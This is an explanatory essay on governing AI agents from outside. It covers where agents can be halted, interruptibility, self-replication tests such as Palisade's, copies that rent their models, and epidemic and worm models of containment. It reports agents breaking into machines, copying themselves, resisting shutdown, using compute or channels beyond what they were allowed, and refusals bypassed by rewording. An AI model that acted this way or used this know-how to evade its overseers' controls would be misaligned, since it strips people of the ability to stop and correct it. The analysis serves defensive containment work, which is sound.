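# Containing AI systems from outside: remote and partial intervention without full human control

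## What it means to govern an AI system from outside and in part

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running code, sending email or using a bank account. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. At ten in the morning, the agent orders the bank to pay out 40,000 dollars. Five minutes later, an employee notices that the invoice is fake and shuts the agent down. The agent does nothing further, but the bank still makes the payment at noon because stopping the agent did not cancel the order. To get the money back, the company has to deal with the bank.

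People who want to contain an AI agent often have little direct control over it. The agent may run in several copies on someone else's machines in another country, with nobody able to watch what it does step by step. Someone can still cut off what it depends on by revoking its passwords, refusing it computing time, letting its permissions lapse or disconnecting its network. Governing an AI system from outside and in part means relying on such measures. How much they achieve when nobody has full control is an open question.

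### The parts of an agent

The agent in the example consists of several things in different places. Its model weights are the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and anyone who has that file and suitable hardware can run the model to produce text. The harness, an ordinary program, gives the model its task and reads its output. When the output contains a request to pay 40,000 dollars, the harness sends the order to the bank. The bank accepts the order because the harness presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets software use an account. All of this needs compute (processors, and time on them) and a network connection between the model, the harness and the bank. The last component is the order itself, which was out of reach of the agent, and of anyone who controls only the agent, once the bank received it.

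In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez relies heavily on the distinction between a model and the program that runs it. When a model is instructed to send an email, it outputs a request, and the program that holds the email account determines whether the email is sent. Likewise, any text a model produces to resist a shutdown has no effect until a program acts on it. Perez argues that because this program is conventional software, conventional measures such as revoking the credential, closing the account or cutting the connection will stop it whatever the model produces.

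This is probably the best reason to think that outside intervention can work. It assumes that someone other than the agent controls the credentials and that the harness has no second set. "The program" is a simplification, as Perez notes. A deployed agent usually has one program that drives the model, others that connect it to tools, and the services those tools use.

### Remote, external and partial

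An intervention is external when it comes from outside the system and does not need the model's cooperation. Closing an agent's bank account is external, but instructing the agent to halt on request is not, because the model's own output determines whether it halts. An intervention is remote when someone applies it from a distance, to something the system depends on, without supervising individual actions. It is partial when it affects only some of the system's copies or resources, or applies only some of the time.

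An intervention can have one of these properties without the others. A technician who pulls a cable in the server room acts externally but not remotely. A stop message sent over the internet to an agent designed to obey it is remote but not external. Revoking one of an agent's three keys from an office in another city has all three properties. This may be the most anyone can do against an agent that someone else runs.

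The alternative is continuous control, in which a person or an automated monitor sees each action before it takes effect and can approve or block it. The payment order would have waited until somebody looked at the invoice. Continuous control is plainly better where it is available, and security guidance that Perez cites already recommends human approval before consequential actions. But it requires intercepting actions between the model and its tools, which in practice means controlling the harness. A human reviewer also has to keep up with the system and stay alert. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, and the research on human oversight that he reviews finds that people lose vigilance when they monitor a process that rarely needs them. An automated monitor solves the speed problem, but an outsider still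 cannot install one in someone else's harness.

Outside intervention requires much less, because it can be done without seeing individual actions, but it is blunt. Revoking the bank credential at five past ten blocks every later payment, including legitimate ones, and does not undo the one made at ten. Something similar happened on a large scale in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

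### Four aims behind the phrase "kill switch"

Outside intervention in an AI system can have at least four aims: stopping the system, slowing it, locating it and limiting its harm. The term "kill switch" obscures these differences because it suggests a single act with a single result.

Stopping an AI system means it takes no further actions. Slowing it leaves it running under tighter limits, such as fewer requests per minute or a ceiling on daily payments. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House since July 2026, would, by Perez's account, let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to throttle or suspend its technology as well as shut it down. Slowing a system is often easier for an outsider than stopping it, and it gives them time to find out what is going on.

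Locating a system means finding out where it runs and who is behind it. People can stop a system without locating it first. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company ended the intrusion before anyone there knew its source.

Limiting harm concerns the agent's effects, whether or not the agent is still running. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computation, shutting down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. After someone halts the agent, the plants take days to return to capacity. The population needs another source of water until then, so a water reserve would help more than any off switch.

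The aims can also conflict. Cutting power to a server stops whatever is running on it, but may corrupt the logs an investigator would need to reconstruct what the agent did.

### What keeps running after a stop

A halting site is a place in an AI system or its supply chain where someone can interrupt the system. Perez lists six and finds that no site allows a complete halt. The table below follows his list but uses "harness" for what he calls the program.

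| Halting site | Who usually controls it | What a stop there does | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | The model produces nothing new | The harness may still carry out instructions it has already received |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The company that deploys the agent | The harness loses a tool, such as the bank's payment interface | The harness may retry, use another tool or take another route |
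| The harness's server | Deploying company or cloud operator | The harness stops | The model still answers everyone else who calls it, and the harness can start again on another server |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The model stops answering requests | The harness, with requests to tools already on their way |
| The compute hardware | Chip maker or regulator | Users lose access to processors | Processors already in someone's hands, since export controls govern acquiring chips and not operating them |
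| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The equipment at that location goes dark | Everything at other locations |

The 40,000-dollar order survives in every row because no interruption at any site undoes messages already sent, orders placed, payments made, or records changed, even when the records are in the deploying company's own systems. Perez calls this the blind spot of stop. He compares it to shutting down a chemical plant, where operators have to follow a set order because cutting the power abruptly can cause the release they are trying to prevent. An agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, and a clean stop has to close each of them in turn.

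The rows for the harness and the model matter most in ordinary cases, because the two usually run on different firms' servers. A company can shut down its own harness without affecting the model. If the model provider stops responding to requests, the harness keeps running and may keep retrying or work through a batch of orders it already holds. Shutting down both requires each firm to shut down its own part.

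Credentials and network connections have no row of their own but fit best under the interfaces, because the harness needs both to act on anything else. The hardware and power rows look the most decisive in theory, but Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments, and none of those in force covers either row.

Perez offers the list as a schematic, neither exhaustive nor an order of shutdown. The July 2026 incident added a seventh site, a shared repository of software components that the agents used to communicate, although OpenAI had meant them only to read it. Closing such a channel would not by itself halt any one agent, but it would presumably make it much harder for the agents to work together.

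### Wiener's warning and the red button

People worried about machines they could not interrupt in time long before AI agents existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued against the common assumption that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. He cited checkers programs that learned from their own games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the people who had programmed them.

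He argued mainly that machines act faster than people, so people may not understand why they should step in until the machine has finished. If a machine works through its data faster than its makers can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. In another example, the owner of an automated bottle factory can stop production at any time, but he goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

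Wiener concluded that where a machine's action is too fast and irrevocable for anyone to intervene, people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He did not propose a better switch. His advice is sound for the builder of a machine but less useful to someone who has to deal with a machine of unknown purpose that is already running.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines a different failure, in which an operator presses a "big red button" in time but the agent learns from being stopped. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error earns a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, which earns it nothing. Outdoor work then earns at most 0.5 per step on average,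 so the robot has an incentive to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to prioritize the boxes outside. For the same reason, an agent that expects reward from a course of action may learn to disable the button.

The remedy is to keep the interruption out of what the agent learns about its task. An interruption becomes a second policy (a rule for choosing actions) that temporarily takes over the agent's behaviour. At each step the agent follows this interruption policy with probability θ × I and its normal policy with probability 1 − θ × I. I expresses whether the situation calls for an interruption, for instance because an operator has sent a remote signal. θ caps the probability of interruption. It starts below 1 and rises towards it, because an agent that is always interrupted in some situation may never explore enough to learn its task. As a result, an operator's signal sometimes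 has no effect while the agent is still learning.

Whether the agent learns to act as if it won't be interrupted again depends on the learning method. Q-learning values each action as if the best available action will follow, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is already safe in this sense. Sarsa values each action by what the agent actually does next, including any interruptions, so it needs a small change to its update rule to be safe.

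The result covers a single learning agent with the mechanism inside it. Orseau and Armstrong state that both θ and I are part of the agent, not its environment. So the agent's designers can use the button in the ways they specify, but it doesn't help a stranger facing an agent built without one. Orseau and Armstrong also left to future work the problem of scheduled interruptions, which the payment agent has too. An agent that is stopped at two o'clock every night, for example, should arrange its current tasks beforehand so that the stop does little damage.

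### Why pulling the plug is not enough

Cutting the power works well for stopping an agent on one machine in one room, though it doesn't undo the effects the agent has already caused. It is harder to do from a distance, even when there is only one copy of the agent. Somebody first has to find out which machine to unplug, and the harness and the model may be in two data centres with two owners. The person who sees the harm usually has no right to enter either building, so they have to ask a company to act, and the agent keeps running while the company considers the request. The agent's server may also share hardware with other customers' servers, which would shut down too if the power were cut.

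Copying is a separate difficulty, and it would remain even if every data centre were next door. The weights are a file and the harness is ordinary software, so a second copy needs only a place to run. A thousand copies in one hall with one power feed are no harder to unplug than a single copy, as long as there are none elsewhere. Once copies run in different places, whoever is shutting them down needs to know how many there are and where, and it may be that nobody knows. Unplugging 99 of 100 copies could be nearly a complete success or nearly worthless, depending on whether the last one can obtain what it needs to start others.

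## What a self-copying AI system needs to keep running

An agent that starts another copy of itself needs the same parts its operator assembled for it. It needs the model weights, or an account with a company that runs a model. It also needs a machine with working software and a way to pay for it all. The copy then keeps running only if nobody finds it and shuts it down. An outsider could try to deny it any of these.

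METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, described this danger in 2024 and called it rogue replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) recounts that METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. In 2024, even the most capable models could not complete every step. In May 2026 Air and colleagues, who work at Palisade Research, reported what they believe to be the first test in which a model completed the whole process, from breaking into a machine to installing a working copy of itself there. We can use their results to identify which dependencies still limit an agent.

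### Getting the weights

Some developers publish the weights of their models. Anyone can download the weights of these open-weight models, and nobody can recall the copies. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers, so the developer's security is the barrier to copying them.

The security around model weights may be a weaker barrier to self-copying than it sounds. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers secure their weights against theft by well-resourced attackers and by the developers' own AI systems. They want this done before AI agents can rapidly improve themselves to the point of causing catastrophes. They also say that this level of security would take years of concerted effort and go far beyond what leading laboratories did at the time.

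An agent working inside an AI company could run a copy of itself there without taking the weights out. Clymer and colleagues describe agents that use the company's own compute for unauthorised work. Wiblin, discussing a 2026 METR report on this danger, attributes the motive to training that rewards models for solving problems by whatever means they find. An unauthorised copy inside the company already has processors and software, and the company pays the running costs. But the company also controls all of these resources, so it can stop the copy once it finds out.

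A closed model that cannot access its own weights can still install another model's. In the Palisade test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into the target machine and set up a working copy of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse the task. The new agent runs on Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded at the same task in only 19% of the runs it did not refuse. A capable closed model could therefore use this method to start a population of weaker agents, but not to copy itself.

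### A machine, software and money

A model has to fit in the memory of the processors that run it. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, and the Palisade researchers ran it on two H100s, data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B needed only one A100, an older processor with the same amount of memory.

Few servers on the internet have processors like these. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to copying outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have them and are also reachable and easy to break into. This scarcity helps an outsider, because expensive machines tend to have owners who can be contacted and who want them back. The advantage may not last, because Qwen3.6-27B is already small enough for a high-end consumer graphics card, by a threshold Air and colleagues take from the research group Epoch AI. If copies could run on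 home computers, an outsider would have many more places to look and often no cloud company to ask for help.

Most attempts used to fail at installing the software. The table shows the share of runs in the Palisade test that reached each step, excluding runs where the model refused. The Claude models tried to install Qwen3.5-122B, while the Qwen models tried to install copies of themselves.

| Model | Full control of the target | Weights on the target | Model server started | Copy answering requests |
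|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4 took over the target every time, but in most runs it failed to move the weights there, and only 2 of its 36 runs ended with a working copy. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 usually produced a working copy. All of the improvement came after the break-in, in moving a very large file and getting a model server to run. No outsider can withhold this skill, and the software is free to download. The difficulty of installation protected people for a while without anyone having to act, but on this evidence that protection is disappearing.

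A copy that rents its machine has to keep paying for it. Air and colleagues put the price of an A100 at $1 to $2 an hour and of two H100s at $5 to $8. Over a 30-day month, a copy of Qwen3.6-27B on an A100 would cost $720 to $1,440, and a copy of Qwen3.5-122B on two H100s would cost $3,600 to $5,760. An agent would have to earn, steal or be given that much for every copy. A copy on a hijacked server avoids the expense, but the server's owner gets the bill and has a reason to investigate.

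### Staying unnoticed

Air and colleagues list several signs that an AI system may be copying itself: large file transfers, unusual processor activity, new model servers and network scanning. All of these also occur in ordinary AI work. The details also varied between runs, so a defender could not rely on one fixed pattern.

Copying may also be faster than detection. Each round of copying took 30 to 60 minutes, which Air and colleagues compared with the median of 10 days that companies took to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant's 2024 report. The comparison is rough, because Mandiant's figure covers intrusions in general. A language model puts a heavy load on a machine, so an owner who needs the processors might notice within hours, while one who leaves them idle might not notice for weeks.

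A copy has to obtain its weights and install its software only once. If the developer later improves its security, or a public repository takes the weights down, new copies may be harder to make, but the existing one keeps running. In some of the Palisade runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from the first machine. Removing the weights from Hugging Face would have prevented those downloads, but the agent still had the original weights to copy.

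A copy needs a machine, electricity and a network connection for as long as it is active. Air and colleagues write that a copy with its own weights has no external dependencies after the transfer. That is true of the model, which can produce text without outside help, but the agent still runs on hardware that belongs to somebody and needs a connection to affect distant computers.

### Carrying the weights or renting the model

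An agent can also copy itself without moving any weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, describes how this could happen with OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness. Each OpenClaw agent is distinguished from the others by a handful of text files that hold its instructions and memory, about 50 kilobytes in all. The underlying model usually belongs to a company that charges for its use. A copy therefore needs only the text files, a server to run the harness and access to a model.

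The text files are more than two million times smaller than the weights in the Palisade test. Over a home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second, the weights would take more than a day to send and the text files a fraction of a second. But a copy made from the text files depends on a model provider for every step it takes.

| What the copy depends on | Copy that carries its weights | Copy that rents its model | Who can cut it off |
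|---|---|---|---|
| A model | The weights, obtained once | An answer from a provider at every step | For weights, the developer, but only before they get out; for a rented model, the provider at any time |
| A machine | A server with powerful processors | Almost any server | The server's owner or the hosting company |
| Software | A model server and a harness | A harness | Hardly anyone, as both are public |
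| Money | Rent for the processors, unless the server is hijacked | Model fees and a cheap or free server | Banks, card companies and some cryptocurrency services |
| Staying unnoticed | Large transfers and heavy processor use can reveal it | It looks like an ordinary web application, but the provider receives its requests | Whoever spots it first, if they can act or find someone who can |

The last column does not include the person who set up the original agent, because they may have lost control of the copies or never have known about them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, find the same pattern in agents generally. As agents move from a single organisation onto the open internet, the available controls shift from those the deploying organisation can apply itself to shared rules, public infrastructure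 and collective action.

For a copy that rents its model, the provider looks like the best place to intervene, because it can refuse requests without knowing where the copy runs or who owns the server. But the provider has to tell the copy's requests apart from those of millions of legitimate users, many of whom run the same harness. An agent that loses one provider can also switch to another, so cutting it off for good may require many companies to act, including small ones that host open-weight models. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that only the most sophisticated models could sustain long-running agents when it was written, which kept the number of useful providers small, but it expects that number to grow.

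Hosting companies have a similar problem, since they can shut down a server on request only if someone identifies it. The essay responds to Moltbunker, a project that claimed to let agents run across a decentralised network with no company in charge. The author thinks Moltbunker is probably a cryptocurrency scam but finds it plausible that something similar could work within a year. An agent running an open-weight model on such a network would be very hard to shut down, while one that relied on an ordinary host and a major model provider would be easy to shut down once someone noticed it.

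Financial services might catch copies that other services miss, although a copy can run on little money. Some hosts offer free servers, and a user may have left the agent with a credit card number. Otherwise the agent has to raise money, and the essay mentions agents that have tried prediction markets, gig work and issuing cryptocurrency tokens. Many of these attempts fail, and the author admits that the successes are hard to separate from hype. Card companies can close an account fairly easily. Blocking tokens is less certain to work, because an agent might issue new ones faster than anyone could shut down the old ones.

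An agent can also easily change its text files, for instance by adding to its own instructions or memory, so copies will differ, and those that spread best will become more common. The essay compares this to evolution and concludes that such a population would be easiest to stop early. Partial measures could make the problem worse. If every major provider blocked its share of the copies, the survivors would be those that had found another model to use, and their descendants would inherit that knowledge in their files.

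*Personality Self-Replicators* nonetheless regards this kind of copying as the lesser danger, closer to a computer virus than to a catastrophe. It assumes that any model able to copy its own weights would be advanced enough to make an AI takeover a real risk. The Palisade result, published a few months later, makes that assumption hard to believe. Qwen3.6-27B, a modest model that runs on a single processor, moved its weights to the target in 56% of the runs in which it did not refuse, and had a working copy running in a third of those runs. Although the targets were easy, models seem to become able to copy their weights well before they can threaten humanity, so defenders may have to deal with both kinds of copying in ordinary software.

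### What the tests measured

The tests differ mainly in how much of the work the researchers had already done for the agent. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025, tests the necessary skills separately: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a secure system, setting up a model on new hardware and persisting there. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it could try each task ten times and needed only one success.

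Allowing ten attempts is generous, because a failed break-in or a rejected payment on the open internet may alert someone. An agent can also score well on separate tasks and still be unlikely to succeed overall, because it has to complete all the steps in a row. If there were five steps and it had an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time.

AISI's later results have the same limitation. According to Air and colleagues, AISI's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, which suggests that individual skills are no longer much of an obstacle. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes the tasks as simplified self-replication, and AISI adds that the improvement has appeared only in controlled, simplified environments. The 60% is a score on test tasks, not the probability that a model could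 escape and spread.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory ran AI agents as services on a cluster, a group of machines under common management, and instructed each agent to keep its service available. An automatic process attacked the service by repeatedly reducing the number of running copies. The only lasting solution was to create a separate deployment that the process was not shrinking.

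Of the 21 model variants, 14 never escaped, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, escaped in 70% of runs. Many models could make copies but put them in the wrong place. Mistral-small-3.1, for example, started new copies in every run, but always within the deployment that the process was cutting back. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded three copies in 80% of its runs, which wasted resources and made it easier to notice, yet it escaped in only 20%.

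This is mildly encouraging for an outsider, since even a crude, repeated reduction defeated two thirds of the models. But the models, which included Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, were already old when the report came out. The experiment also has little bearing on the open internet, because the agents already had permission to start new software on the cluster and did not have to steal weights, find hardware or pay for anything. Whoever ran the cluster could presumably have deleted every copy, including the ones that escaped the automatic process.

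An earlier experiment that Air and colleagues cite came closer to copying between machines. In 2025 Pan and colleagues gave the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B direct access to a target, and it replicated itself there in 70% of attempts. In the Palisade test, the agent started without that access and received one prompt that named the target machine and told it to break in and install a copy. It then had to find the security flaw, obtain a login, move the weights and start the model without further help.

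The success rates in this test depend heavily on whether refusals count as failures. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so its 19% success rate represents 9 successes in the remaining 47. It succeeded in 7% of all runs. Counting all runs also lowers the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 33% to 15%, and for Opus 4.6 from 81% to 72%. Air and colleagues exclude refusals because they want to measure ability, and because rewording the request often got around them. Anyone can also remove an open-weight model's safety training by training it further. Excluding refusals seems right if a criminal is directing the agent. It is less obviously right if the agent copies itself on its own initiative, since a tendency to refuse might then prevent the attempt.

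Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. They saved the machine that a successful agent had set up and launched an attack on another target from it. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of these second-generation runs and 6% of third-generation runs, again excluding refusals. In a separate demonstration, they gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each new copy launching the next attack. The researchers ended the experiment while the last copy could still continue.

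The chain of copies spanned three continents, but distance was not the main difficulty. The researchers had rented all four machines, each with a suitable processor. They had also built one simple flaw into each target and arranged for every copy to find the next target under the same name. None of the targets had the defences of a real company, such as a web application firewall or an intrusion detection system, and the targets stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. The test therefore shows that an agent can copy itself once it is given an easy target. How often an agent could find such a target for itself remains unmeasured.

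However, the spring 2026 figures are likely to understate what later models can do against the same targets. The researchers neither trained a model for the task nor tuned the harness to it. Many of the failures came from transfers that timed out or from the agent running out of working memory, and better software could fix both. Success rates also rose sharply from one model release to the next.

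### Ability and inclination

In all of these tests, researchers gave the agent a reason to copy itself. Palisade asked for copies, and Liu and colleagues set a goal that the agent could reach only by making one. Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. But in a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster and came under operational pressure. A model's inclination to copy itself therefore seems to depend on the situation.

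In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said they worried more about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking methods than about AI getting out of control on its own. A person who launches an agent on purpose can make up for whatever it lacks by paying its bills, choosing its targets or restarting it after a shutdown. That makes the copies harder to eliminate, but it also gives investigators a person to look for.

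While AI systems' measured ability to replicate themselves rose, AI companies relaxed their rules on it. Anthropic's safety policy originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. Air and colleagues report that the 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint that did not require those safeguards, and that the 2026 version removed it from the policy's thresholds. OpenAI moved autonomous replication into a research category, so it no longer determines whether the company can release a model.

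## How much removal is enough

A population of AI copies shrinks if and only if copies disappear faster than they start new ones. If each copy starts new copies at an average rate of b per day and disappears at a rate of d per day, a population of N copies gains bN and loses dN each day. Over t days, it changes by a factor of e^((b − d)t).

Epidemiologists express the same condition with the reproduction number R, here the average number of new copies that one copy starts before it disappears. A copy lasts 1/d days on average and starts b new copies a day, so R = b/d. If R is below 1, each generation is smaller than the one before and the population dies out. An outsider can therefore succeed without catching every copy quickly, as long as copies start fewer than one new copy each on average.

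How far R is below 1 also matters. One copy leaves R successors on average, those leave R², and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − R) copies including the original. That is 2 copies if R is 0.5 and 20 if R is 0.95.

### Copies that nobody can reach

So far every copy has been equally easy to remove, which is unrealistic. A cloud company may shut down a copy on its servers within a day or two of a complaint, while a copy on a neglected machine may run until the machine breaks. Let coverage, c, be the share of new copies that land where someone can remove them, at rate d. The others are hidden, and disappear only through ordinary failures such as a crash or an unpaid bill, at a much lower rate m. The reproduction number is then

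R = c × b/d + (1 − c) × b/m

As a made-up example, suppose b is 0.1, so a copy starts a new one every ten days. If d is 0.5 and m is 0.02, a reachable copy lasts two days on average and a hidden one lasts fifty. A reachable copy then leaves 0.2 successors, and a hidden copy leaves 5.

| Coverage | R | Population in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | Doubles every 9 days |
| 50% | 2.60 | Doubles every 20 days |
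| 80% | 1.16 | Doubles every 6 months |
| 90% | 0.68 | Halves every 3 months |
| 95% | 0.44 | Halves every 7 weeks |

The threshold, where R equals 1, is at about 83% coverage. Faster removal hardly changes it. If reachable copies lasted one day instead of two, the threshold would fall to 82%, and if they lasted an hour, to just over 80%. Instant removal would eliminate only the first term of the formula. Hidden copies would still have to leave fewer than one successor per new copy, averaged over all new copies, which requires coverage above 1 − m/b, or 80%. Faster removal therefore cannot make up for coverage below that level. Much slower removal would raise the threshold substantially. If reachable copies lasted eight days, it would be 95%, and at ten days no coverage short of 100% would be enough.

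Other changes help more than speed. If hidden copies lasted 25 days instead of 50, perhaps because more owners routinely reinstalled their servers, the threshold would drop to 65%. Halving the rate at which copies start new ones would lower it to about 63%.

The threshold looks less dramatic in the last column than it does in R. At 80% coverage the population never dies out, but its doubling time rises from nine days to six months. At 90% it does die out, but slowly, because most of the remaining copies are hidden and nobody is removing them.

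### Why a reproduction number below 1 may not be enough

The formula assumes that all copies find new places in the same way, but hidden copies might place their successors mostly in other hidden places. For example, an agent on a badly run network may find its next machine on that network. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies the next-generation matrix, a standard epidemiological tool for uneven spread, to unsafe behaviour that passes between agents through messages and shared files. No weights are copied in that case, but the same mathematics applies when they are. Each entry gives the average number of successors of one kind that a copy of the same or another kind leaves. R is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the population eventually grows in each generation.

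If the rates stay the same but reachable copies place 90% of their successors in reachable places and hidden copies place only half of theirs there, a reachable copy leaves 0.18 reachable successors and 0.02 hidden ones, while a hidden copy leaves 2.5 of each. The hidden copies then sustain themselves without the reachable ones, and R is about 2.5 instead of 0.68. Investigators could easily miss this because they catch only reachable copies, and tracing those copies' successors would lead them to estimate coverage at 90%.

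*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) gives further cases in which R below 1 is not enough. In one, an authorised population of agents keeps producing unauthorised copies, so the number of unauthorised copies need not fall to zero even though each unauthorised lineage dies out. With b = 0.1, d = 0.5 and every copy reachable, one new arrival a day would sustain an average of 2.5 copies indefinitely. If the source grows without limit, so does the number of unauthorised copies. The response then has to deal with the source as well as the copies.

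Cadotte also shows that two controls can each eliminate a population when applied alone but make it grow when alternated. Suppose an agent has copies on the servers of two cloud companies. Under the first rule, each copy at the first company starts two at the second and then disappears, while copies at the second company disappear without starting any. The second rule swaps the two companies. Either rule alone ends the population within two generations. Switching rules every generation doubles it each time, provided the copies start at the company where the rule in force lets them multiply. Real controls would not be such exact opposites, but companies that take turns blocking an agent could produce a weaker version of this effect.

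Two lineages that would each decline alone can both grow if each helps the other reproduce. Removal also selects for copies that survive it. If some copies tend to choose hidden places and pass that tendency on, c falls over time even if the response stays the same.

### Late starts and lucky endings

Before anyone acts, a population that loses no copies grows by a factor of e^(bT) in T days. At b = 0.1, it grows by a factor of 2.7 in ten days and 20 in thirty. The delay doesn't affect R once the response begins, so a response with enough coverage still works, but after thirty days it has to remove 20 times as many copies, and more of them will be hidden.

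Faster copying makes these figures much larger. If every copy could start a new one every hour, the formula would give a factor of about 26 billion after a day, but suitable machines would run out long before then. At that speed the formula is of little use for predicting the eventual size of the population, but a response that took days to begin would probably come after copies had taken most of the machines within reach.

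Chance matters when there are few copies. Suppose b is greater than d, so that the population grows on average. A single copy may still disappear before it starts another. Let q be the probability that one copy's entire line dies out. The next thing to happen is either its removal, with probability d/(b + d), or the start of a second copy, after which both lines have to die out:

q = d/(b + d) + b/(b + d) × q²

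The equation has two solutions, 1 and d/b, and when b exceeds d the correct one is d/b. For n independent copies, the probability is (d/b)^n.

This partly answers whether unplugging 99 of 100 copies is worth much. If the last copy and all its descendants are hidden, with b = 0.1 and a removal rate of 0.02, the population has a 20% chance of dying out on its own. Otherwise it returns to 100 copies in about two months. If the responders raise the removal rate to 0.08, which is still too low to make a large population shrink, the chance of extinction rises to 80%. At that same rate, the chance would be 11% with ten copies left and 1% with twenty. A thorough sweep can therefore eliminate a population that slow, steady removal never would.

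The formula also assumes that copies differ in their number of successors only through luck. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which studies attacks that spread between the memories of simulated AI agents, finds that a few agents do most of the spreading. Epidemiologists describe such unevenness with a dispersion parameter k, which is smaller when spread is more uneven. The formula above corresponds to k = 1. At R = 2, it gives a single line a 50% chance of dying out, but at k = 0.1 the chance would be about 89%. Uneven spread makes most outbreaks fail early and the few that succeed grow very quickly.

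### What worm research found

The best evidence on these questions comes from computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine without human help. On 19 July 2001, the worm Code Red infected almost 360,000 computers in fourteen hours. It tried internet addresses at random, and about one address in 11,930 belonged to a vulnerable machine. An infected machine making ten attempts a second would take about twenty minutes to find its first.

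*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated how well two defences could contain such a worm. It counted a defence as fully effective if, with 95% certainty, it held the infection to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. The first, a blacklist, blocks traffic from machines known to be infected, so it needs a new entry for each one. The second, a content filter, recognises the worm's code, so one update blocks every infected machine's attempts.

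Even with every machine on the internet taking part, the blacklist had to react to each infection within twenty minutes. This is the R = 1 condition again, since a machine blocked within twenty minutes infects fewer than one other on average. The content filter had to react only once, within two hours. To hold infection to 10% against a worm ten times faster, a blacklist would have had to react within 3 minutes and a content filter within 18.

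With AI copies, taking down servers one at a time as people find them resembles blacklisting, while cutting off something that all copies depend on, such as a shared model provider, resembles filtering and allows a slower reaction. Moore and colleagues point out that filtering would lose its advantage against a worm that constantly rewrote its own code. An AI agent may likewise copy itself differently each time, so recognising copies by their behaviour may be closer to blacklisting.

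Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everyone takes part. When 75% of customer networks filtered Code Red within two hours, the worm still reached more than 25% of vulnerable machines. When the 40 best-connected internet providers did the filtering, it reached less than 5%. But against a worm making 100 attempts a second, even the 100 best-connected providers could not keep infection below 18%, although they reacted in less than a second and covered 98.9% of the paths between vulnerable machines.

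Such a small gap matters because an infected machine making 100 attempts a second would find nearly 700 vulnerable machines a day early in the outbreak. With 1.1% of the paths open, it would still infect about seven a day, however quickly the other paths were blocked. The simulation did not include cleanup, so infected machines kept spreading the worm for the full 24 hours.

The simulated outbreaks also varied by chance. After four hours without any defence, Code Red had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but defenders would have had to plan for 80% to be prepared for 95 outbreaks out of 100. Moore and colleagues warn that a system designed for the average outbreak will fail regularly.

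*Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) describes a way to contain a worm without detecting it. Each machine may contact only a limited number of different addresses over a long period, such as a month. A machine that reaches the limit goes offline until someone has checked it for infection. If the limit is M addresses and a share p of all addresses is vulnerable, an infected machine finds M × p victims on average. The worm is certain to die out if and only if M is at most 1/p, which is 11,930 for Code Red. An infected machine in Moore and colleagues' simulation would make about that many attempts in twenty minutes. The address limit and the time limit match because both mark the point where an infected machine finds one victim on average.

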